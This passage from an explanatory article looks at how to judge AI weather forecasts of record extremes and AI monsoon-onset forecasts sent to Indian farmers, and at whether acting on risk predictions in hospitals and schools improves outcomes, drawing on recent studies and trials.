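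HRES is a single simulation of how the weather could develop. If it behaved like a random draw from the distribution above, it would forecast more than 40°C on about 16 days in 100, which is the right number of records, though often on the wrong days. Two studies published in October 2026 therefore object to comparing HRES with forecasts of the mean: *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues) and *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues).

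The objection explains the missing records and the growing shortfall, but probably not all of HRES's advantage. In the example, a random draw would do worse than the mean forecast on the record days, with a typical error of 3.8°C rather than 3.2°C. Wessel and colleagues found that on record days in 2022, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's other simulations more than 80% of the time. A random draw would be above it only about half the time. HRES therefore either contained extra information about the records or tended to be warmer than the other simulations.

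The results also depend on the reference data. Zhang and colleagues mainly scored the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against the estimate of current conditions from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model. On heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was ECMWF's estimate. On wind records, HRES was better with either reference.

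### AI ensembles and record heat

Weather services usually get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model itself. If 8 of 50 forecasts break the old record, the predicted chance of a new record is 16%. Newer AI models also produce ensembles, so researchers can compare them with conventional ensembles.

Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They used temperature forecasts for all land areas in 2022, made 12 hours to five days ahead, and defined records relative to the years 1979 to 2017. They also tested a version of the ensemble with a simple statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which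 is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | Records observed for each one predicted, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensemble | – | 39% to 45% | 1.48 |
| The same, corrected | 14% | 9% to 16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11% to 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9% to 17% | 0.97 |

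The heatwave of July 2022 illustrates the third column. Only 12 hours before London reached its record temperature, every forecast in the physics-based ensemble was too low, while the AI models gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the record.

The corrected ensemble missed about as few records as the AI models did, which suggests that much of the raw ensemble's difficulty with records came from too little spread, a known fault that weather services can partly correct. But the correction was too strong, so the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. The AI models had better Brier scores than both the raw and corrected ensembles.

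The AI models had better Brier scores than the raw ensemble for record extremes on every continent. WeatherNext 2 improved the score by more than 30% in Asia but by only 9% to 12% in Australia and the southern hemisphere outside the tropics, where WeatherGen improved it by 1% to 2%.

These results measure forecasts against ECMWF's estimate of current conditions, and both AI models had learned partly from such estimates. When measured against ERA5 instead, most of the AI models' advantage disappeared, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. The two datasets differ on which records occurred. ECMWF's estimates contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both.

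Wessel and colleagues therefore tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for station records by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead, when it is daytime over most land. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. This is the most convincing evidence for the AI models, because neither was trained directly on the station data, though both reference datasets use it. Still, about half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

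### Cold, wind and records broken by a wide margin

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on forecasts of heat, cold and wind over land in 2022, made two to ten days ahead. The ensembles were WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of the model behind WeatherGen. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 and also looked at records broken by up to two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. Their main score in effect adds up the Brier scores for every temperature or wind speed beyond the record, so it penalises forecasts that miss a record or get its size wrong.

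Measured against ERA5, all four models beat the physics-based ensemble on temperature records. Two days ahead, they improved the score by 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the improvements were only 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. For heat, the two-day advantage grew to between 55% and 62% when the threshold was two standard deviations above the record, whereas a soft upper limit would be expected to shrink it.

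For wind records two days ahead, three of the models scored 16% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days and two standard deviations beyond the record, only ArchesWeatherGen still scored better than the ensemble, while WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast scored slightly worse.

A model can improve its score without giving better warnings of record extremes. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record occurred, where it gave records a lower probability. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the physics-based ensemble predicted heat extremes about eight times as often as they occurred, so the AI models could improve their scores a lot by raising fewer false alarms. Only 28 such extremes occurred, counting each grid cell and time separately, and on those WeatherNext 2's overall error was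 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. On the equivalent cold extremes, however, WeatherNext 2's loss on the tail score was about half the physics-based ensemble's.

Scoring only the cases in which records occurred would also be misleading, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score very well. Both October studies therefore score all cases. But a score over all cases combines results that matter to different users. The Brier score is an equal mixture of the simple losses that Gibbs and Tibshirani use, one for each threshold from 0 to 1. It can improve while the losses rise for someone who evacuates a care home whenever the risk is above 5%, so that person needs the results for the 5% threshold.

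The October studies refute the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, but they don't show that the models will do well in every kind of unprecedented weather. Neither study tested extreme rainfall, tropical cyclones or wind gusts, and both tested the AI ensembles mainly on 2022. ECMWF has increased its ensemble's resolution since 2022. In Van Velthoven and colleagues' study, the AI models' advantage in forecasting record heat grew with the size of the record, but that growth may partly reflect a mismatch between the physics-based model and ERA5, which supplied the thresholds. For three of the four AI models, the advantage at the record itself generally disappeared when the study used ECMWF's estimate instead of ERA5 as the truth, though it mostly returned for larger records.

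### Defining the monsoon for people who plant

Researchers working on the Indian monsoon started instead from a farmer's decision about when to plant. Farmers who depend on rain want to plant soon after the rainy season begins, but if they plant after an early shower and a dry spell follows, the crop may fail. Most public forecasts have predicted when the monsoon reaches Kerala, at India's southern tip, which is a poor guide to when the rains will start elsewhere.

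Masiwal and colleagues adapted a definition from agricultural research. The season starts locally with the first five-day wet spell that brings at least as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days. Checking for a later dry spell would require forecasting an extra month, so in their tests they instead required the wet spell to come after the monsoon's usual arrival date in Kerala, which excludes many early false starts.

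Researchers tested six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model against rain-gauge data, measuring the average error in days, the share of onsets missed, and the rate of false alarms. They made forecasts twice a week from the start of May instead of choosing starting dates to suit a known onset. A test that begins a few days before a known onset can't show how often a model would have predicted one too early.

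For monsoon onsets up to 15 days ahead in central India, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those from using the average historical date. The models also missed fewer onsets, with about as many false alarms. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the historical date. GraphCast, which does well on global scores, did worse, with larger errors and more false alarms in every period tested. No model was best on every measure and in every region. FuXi had competitive average errors but in some years predicted no onset all summer, which an average error in days can hide.

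The evidence is thin because each place has only one onset a year, and most of the AI models had trained on nearly all years from 1979 to 2018. To get a larger test, the researchers also ran the models on 1965 to 1978. Forecasts for those years may be less accurate because satellites didn't yet provide good starting conditions.

### Beating what farmers already know

The average historical date is an unrealistically weak baseline late in the season. If the rains usually start on 15 June and it is still dry on 26 June, a farmer knows that they are late and will probably come soon. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger baseline that updates the historical probabilities each week that the rains have not begun. In one region, the historical chance of onset in the week after 26 June is 9%. But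 the rains start after that date in only about 21% of years, so for a farmer who has seen no onset yet, the chance is about 42% (roughly 9/21).

Beyond the first week, the AI models didn't reliably beat this baseline on their own, so a farmer who trusted them completely could have ended up with worse information than before. Their raw probabilities were also too high. The researchers therefore combined two AI models, NeuralGCM from Google and AIFS from ECMWF, with the updated historical probabilities, using a form of logistic regression that weights each source differently at each lead time and calibrates the result. The combined forecast gives less weight to a predicted wet spell on dates when wet spells are often false starts.

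The combined forecast gave a probability for each of the next four weeks. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, with each year left out of the fitting in turn, its Brier score for the first week was about 15% better than the updated baseline's and 25% better than the fixed historical baseline's. Comparing it only with the fixed baseline would therefore have made it look considerably more valuable to farmers. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks, or three in the data from 1965 to 1978. The AI models' training data included some of the years from 2000 onwards, which may have inflated the results.

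Aitken and colleagues chose to send probabilities because farmers differ in ways that forecasters can't see. Suppose one farmer has the same losses as the doctors in the earlier example, 4 for planting too early and 1 for waiting too long, while a neighbour with irrigation loses 1 for either mistake. If the chance of continued rain is 70%, the neighbour should plant and the first farmer should wait. A message that only announced the monsoon would lead both to plant, raising the first farmer's average loss from 0.7 to 1.2.

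The researchers prove that a calibrated probability serves farmers better than a yes-or-no message made from it, whatever the farmers' costs. The proof can't show that a particular forecast is calibrated, so they relied on the tests on past years for that.

### Messages to 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent the combined forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states and updated them weekly. That year's monsoon was a hard test because it reached the mainland eight days early, on 24 May, then stopped moving north for more than two weeks from 29 May. On 20 May, both AI models had predicted the long dry period. The combined forecast's Brier score was about 20% better than the fixed historical probabilities' score. Part of that margin arose because the historical probabilities did badly, since the combined forecast was about as accurate as in a typical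 year.

The timing of the messages was less successful. In seven of the 28 large areas that received forecasts, the rains had already started, by the planting definition, before the first message. Aitken and colleagues leave late messages out of their accuracy figures because the lateness doesn't reflect the quality of the forecasting model, but farmers who received those messages got no warning that the rains were coming.

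India's weather service launched its own AI-based monsoon forecasting system in May 2026. It issues weekly probabilities for 3,196 administrative blocks up to four weeks ahead, with a stated error of four days, according to Business Standard's *IMD launches two AI-enabled monsoon forecast models for first time in India* (2026). A farmer can't tell from the stated error alone how often the forecast leads to planting before a false start, or whether it improves on what the farmer already knows.

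The evidence on what farmers did with the 2025 messages comes mainly from surveys. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that 31% to 52% of farmers in telephone surveys in two states said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys don't show what these farmers would have done without a forecast.

A randomised trial in the state of Odisha addresses a narrower question. Farmers in all the blocks studied were due to receive the text messages, and those in 57 randomly chosen blocks also got voice calls. The trial measures the effect of adding the calls (Harigaya, 2025, *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)*), so it can't show what effect the forecasts had compared with no forecast. The first survey reached 2,058 farmers. A second, on yields, sales and spending, was planned for February 2026, according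 to the AEA RCT Registry (2026). The charity Precision Development (PxD), which helped run the programme, lists crop losses and harvests among the outcomes to be studied, but its *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* gave no results as of July 2026.

In Precision Development's *Pioneering AI powered weather forecasting for 38 million Indian farmers*, the economist Michael Kremer, who co-founded PxD and co-wrote both monsoon papers, says such forecasts likely earn farmers more than $100 for every dollar the government spends. His figure is an estimate, not a measurement of the 2025 programme. *The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2024), reports an earlier trial of a different forecast, which supports the idea that monsoon forecasts can be useful. The trial randomly assigned 250 villages to receive a forecast, insurance or neither, and farmers who got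 the forecast changed how much land they cultivated, which crops they grew and how much they spent.

Even complete harvest data for 2025 would be hard to interpret. Aitken and colleagues point out that a farmer warned of a possible dry spell may sensibly buy drought-tolerant seed that yields less in a good year. If the rains then turn out well, the harvest is smaller than it would have been without the forecast. They propose instead to test whether farmers change their decisions when they receive a forecast. In their model, such a change shows that the forecast benefits farmers on average, but only if the farmers understand it correctly.

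## Whether acting on the predictions improves outcomes

A monsoon forecast doesn't change when the rain comes, but staff who act on a hospital score may prevent the illness it predicts. The omniprediction inequality doesn't account for this because it compares every rule on the same outcomes. An accurate test shows only how well the scores matched outcomes under the care the tested patients received. Neither the inequality nor the test shows that patients will do better once staff use the score.

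### When accuracy and benefit move in opposite directions

Suppose a score puts the risk of falling ill at 0.1 for 800 patients and 0.5 for another 200. The score is calibrated when nobody receives a preventive drug, so 80 patients in the first group and 100 in the second fall ill. The hospital then gives the drug to everyone who scores 0.5, and only 20 of those 200 fall ill. The drug has prevented 80 illnesses, but the score now looks miscalibrated, because it predicts that 50% of the treated group will fall ill and only 10% do. The AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.50, since both groups now fall ill at the same rate. A hospital that judged the score by its accuracy might stop using it.

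Acting on a model's predictions can also make outcomes worse while the model's AUROC improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without treatment, while 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive with it and 20 without it. The new policy then leads to 20 more deaths within six months, and the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

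A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But if the hospital retrained the model on the new records, the model would predict 20% and look calibrated again. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital withholds ECMO from stem-cell transplant patients because a model predicts low survival, and the technology then improves, the hospital won't find out that these patients could now benefit.

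Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so a higher AUROC means either that outcomes improved in the group with better prospects or that they worsened in the other group.

| Before the model | With the model, treat only | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
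|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | Patients with a poor outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone treated | Patients with a poor outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody treated | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone treated | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |

They also prove that if a model in this setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment didn't change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That seems too strong, because a hospital could stop giving radiotherapy to the patients it doesn't help. Survival would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but those patients would avoid the side effects.

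### Predicting the result of each action

Acting on a forecast can make it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a government orders social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Suppose distancing always prevents an outbreak, and an outbreak always happens without it. Then a forecast above one half is followed by few cases and any other forecast by many, so no single probability is right. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a separate forecast for each policy, predicting many cases without distancing and few with it.

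The same approach can serve many users. Suppose patient A has a 30% risk of illness without a bedside check and 10% with one, while patient B's risks are 50% and 45%. If an illness counts as a loss of 10 and a check as a loss of 1, checking A reduces the expected loss from 3 to 2, but checking B raises it from 5 to 5.5. A nurse following an ordinary risk score would go to B, whose risk is higher. Another user, for whom an illness is a loss of 30, should check both patients, and can work this out from the same four probabilities.

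Kim and Perdomo developed this idea into performative omniprediction. Their predictor gives the probability of the outcome under each possible decision, given a case's features, and each user chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss. The guarantee has the same form as in standard omniprediction, except that each comparison rule's loss is measured on the outcomes its own decisions would produce.

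The developer doesn't need to know in advance how decisions affect outcomes, but the guarantee holds only for certain kinds of effects. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) assumes that the outcome is yes or no and that its probability depends only on the person's features and a decision from a finite list. This excludes cases where checking one patient delays the check on another, because the second patient's risk then depends on the decision about the first.

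The developer also needs data that show what happens under each decision. If every high-risk patient in the records received a check, the records alone can't show what would have happened without one. The simplest remedy is for the developer to assign some decisions at random. If there are two decisions and each is equally likely, about half of the patients will receive the one that any given rule recommends, and their outcomes show how well the rule would do.

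Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that even when a published prediction can influence the outcome in any way, a developer can still find predictions that are multicalibrated for a chosen set of checks. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√n after n observations. But these predictions can be useless. Suppose a student's chance of graduating always equals whatever probability the school announces. Announcing 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone tell which students will graduate. If the school announced 100% instead, its predictions would still be perfectly calibrated and every student would graduate.

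Testing is also harder when people react to predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) consider an app whose existing and potential users may both respond to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite. The more a prediction changes behaviour, the less its maker can learn about the wider population from the existing users' results.

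### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Past records may also lack the outcome for many people, such as the loan applicants a lender rejected. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in hospitals, where only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test have a result, and doctors don't choose those patients at random.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, estimate how well a model would predict in a new hospital when the old hospital's outcomes are selective and the new hospital has none at all. Let L be the model's loss on a patient and D be 1 if the old hospital recorded the outcome and 0 if it didn't. Let π(x) be the chance that it recorded the outcome of a patient with features x, and w(x) the density ratio between the hospitals. Then

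average loss in the new hospital = E_old[ w(x) · D · L / π(x) ].

Suppose 80% of the old hospital's patients are young, compared with 30% at the new hospital. The old hospital records outcomes for 50% of its young patients and 10% of its old ones. The model's average loss is 0.1 for young patients and 0.3 for old ones. The average over the recorded outcomes is 0.11. Correcting only for the missing outcomes raises it to 0.14, and correcting only for the mix of ages raises it to 0.16. The formula corrects for both and gives 0.24, which is the true average loss at the new hospital.

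Weighting the records makes the estimate noisier. Each recorded old patient gets a weight of 3.5/0.1 = 35 and each young one 0.375/0.5 = 0.75, so a few unusual old patients could distort the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore also predict the model's loss from the patients' features, average those predictions over the new hospital, and use the weighted records only to correct the predictions' errors. This makes the estimate less sensitive to mistakes in either the predictions or the weights, because its bias depends on the product of their errors.

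The method needs four assumptions:

- Among patients with the same recorded features, whether the old hospital recorded an outcome is unrelated to what the outcome was.
- Covariate shift holds between the hospitals.
- Every kind of patient in the old hospital had some chance of a recorded outcome.
- The density ratio has an upper limit, so no kind of patient in the new hospital is missing from the old one.

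The first two can't be tested directly with the available data. The first fails if, for example, a doctor orders a test because a patient looks pale, but the paleness isn't in the record.

Ulichney and Coston tested the method on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions in the United States. They trained a model on one hospital and estimated its error in three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They used the patients' real features but simulated the outcomes and the decisions about whose outcomes to record, so that they could compare the estimates with a known truth. Their method had the least bias in all three hospitals. Its typical error was among the lowest, but methods that corrected for only one problem did about as well in some cases.

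The researchers then used real laboratory results, such as signs of heart damage. The methods sometimes gave quite different estimates, but nobody knows which was most accurate, because the untested patients have no results. In further simulations, every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both testing and outcomes, and when the researchers introduced concept shift.

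Even a perfect estimate of this kind measures only how well the model would predict in the new hospital. To learn whether using the model improves outcomes, someone has to compare patients whose treatment depended on its predictions with similar patients whose treatment didn't.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's education department ran a dropout warning system from 2012 to 2023. It used more than 40 features to predict each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time, and labelled students low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 students whose graduation results were known.

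The system ranked students fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. But the scores understated students' chances of graduating, especially for White students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. Schools that helped the lowest scorers first would therefore have put White students ahead of non-White students at equal risk. Multicalibration could correct this kind of error.

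The researchers used a regression discontinuity design to test whether the labels helped. A student got the high-risk label if the predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Students just above and just below this cut-off are nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates there suggests that the label affected graduation.

| Change of label | Effect on graduation rate | 95% confidence interval | Students |
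|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 | 1,888 |

The results are consistent with either no effect or a large one. A gain of 4.8 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The design also covers only students near a cut-off and measures the effect of a higher-risk label, not the effect of the whole system. Students far below the cut-off might have benefited more or less.

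The result may be uncertain because schools didn't know what to do with the warnings. The department advised them to start with high-risk students, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response.

Perdomo and colleagues think the main obstacle was a lack of effective help, not difficulty in finding the students who needed it. They trained one model on all the features and another only on features of schools and districts. Of the 11% of students that the first model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the second model. Help that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would raise the state's graduation rate by 0.55 points, whichever group received it.

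This argument assumes that the help works equally well for both groups. Tutoring might do more for students with low marks, whom the individual model is better at finding, or for students who are already close to graduating. The simpler model also misses struggling students in good schools. But two earlier randomised trials of school warning systems give some support to the view that warnings alone do little. One, with 73 schools, found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on its other measures, such as suspensions and low grades. The other, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

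### Trials and near-trials in hospitals

*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of research related to nursing, reports mixed results from hospital studies. In one controlled study, patients had shorter stays and lower mortality when staff used a machine-learning monitor for sepsis, but another study found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. A third study compared patients near the threshold for a deterioration alert, much as the Wisconsin study compared students, and estimated that the alert reduced the number of patients who needed their care escalated. The fall rate dropped immediately after the introduction of a tool for predicting falls, but injuries from falls did not decrease.

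The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. In one reviewed study, mortality appeared lower after a hospital introduced its tool than before. When the researchers subtracted the change in a comparison group over the same period, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that the tool had no effect.

A year-long study of cardiac-arrest alerts, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, reported a much larger benefit. Of 35,627 admissions to general wards, 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 1,409 of these patients within 24 hours, and about 15 of them (1.06%) had a cardiac arrest, compared with about 31 (2.07%) of the other 1,497. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the patients who were reassessed or treated had a 46% lower risk of cardiac arrest and 35% lower mortality in hospital.

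But the staff's response determined which group a patient was in. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* criticises a sepsis study that made a similar comparison and reported 18.7% lower mortality when staff confirmed an alert within three hours. Staff may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, or to patients who are more obviously ill, and both can affect survival whether or not the alert helps. The cardiac-arrest study may also have counted patients whose hearts stopped before anyone could respond as patients whom staff didn't reassess, which would make responding look more effective than it was.

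Random assignment avoids these problems. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is a protocol for testing such a system at several South Korean hospitals. The trial uses a stepped-wedge design, in which groups such as wards or hospitals start using the tool at different times, in random order. Researchers can compare groups that have the tool with groups still waiting for it during the same period, so they are less likely to mistake a general improvement in care for an effect of the tool.

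### What a trial can settle

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of a deployed model. Such a trial gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the predictions and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. It can show whether access improved outcomes on average, even if the model is miscalibrated and nobody knows why caregivers respond to only some alerts.

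A disappointing result is harder to interpret, because the model may have flagged the wrong patients, staff may have ignored it, or the treatment may not have worked. Each problem calls for a different remedy, and the average outcome alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

A trial's result applies to one use of the model in one setting. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold, staff get more alerts and may respond to fewer of them. If it uses the same score to decide whom to discharge, the trial of bedside alerts provides almost no evidence about that decision. The model may also change before the trial ends. Wisconsin trained new models every year, but an eighth-grade student doesn't graduate until more than four years after getting a score. By the time a trial could measure graduation rates, the state would have replaced the model several times.

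Trials also need many patients when the outcome is rare. Suppose an alert system halves the risk of cardiac arrest among flagged patients, from 2.07% to 1.06%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 2,400 flagged patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this. At 2,906 alerts a year, enrolling them would take about 20 months. If the true reduction were half as large, it would take more than seven years. Randomising whole wards usually requires even more patients, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Few hospitals could run such a trial for one model, let alone for every score their software supplier offers.
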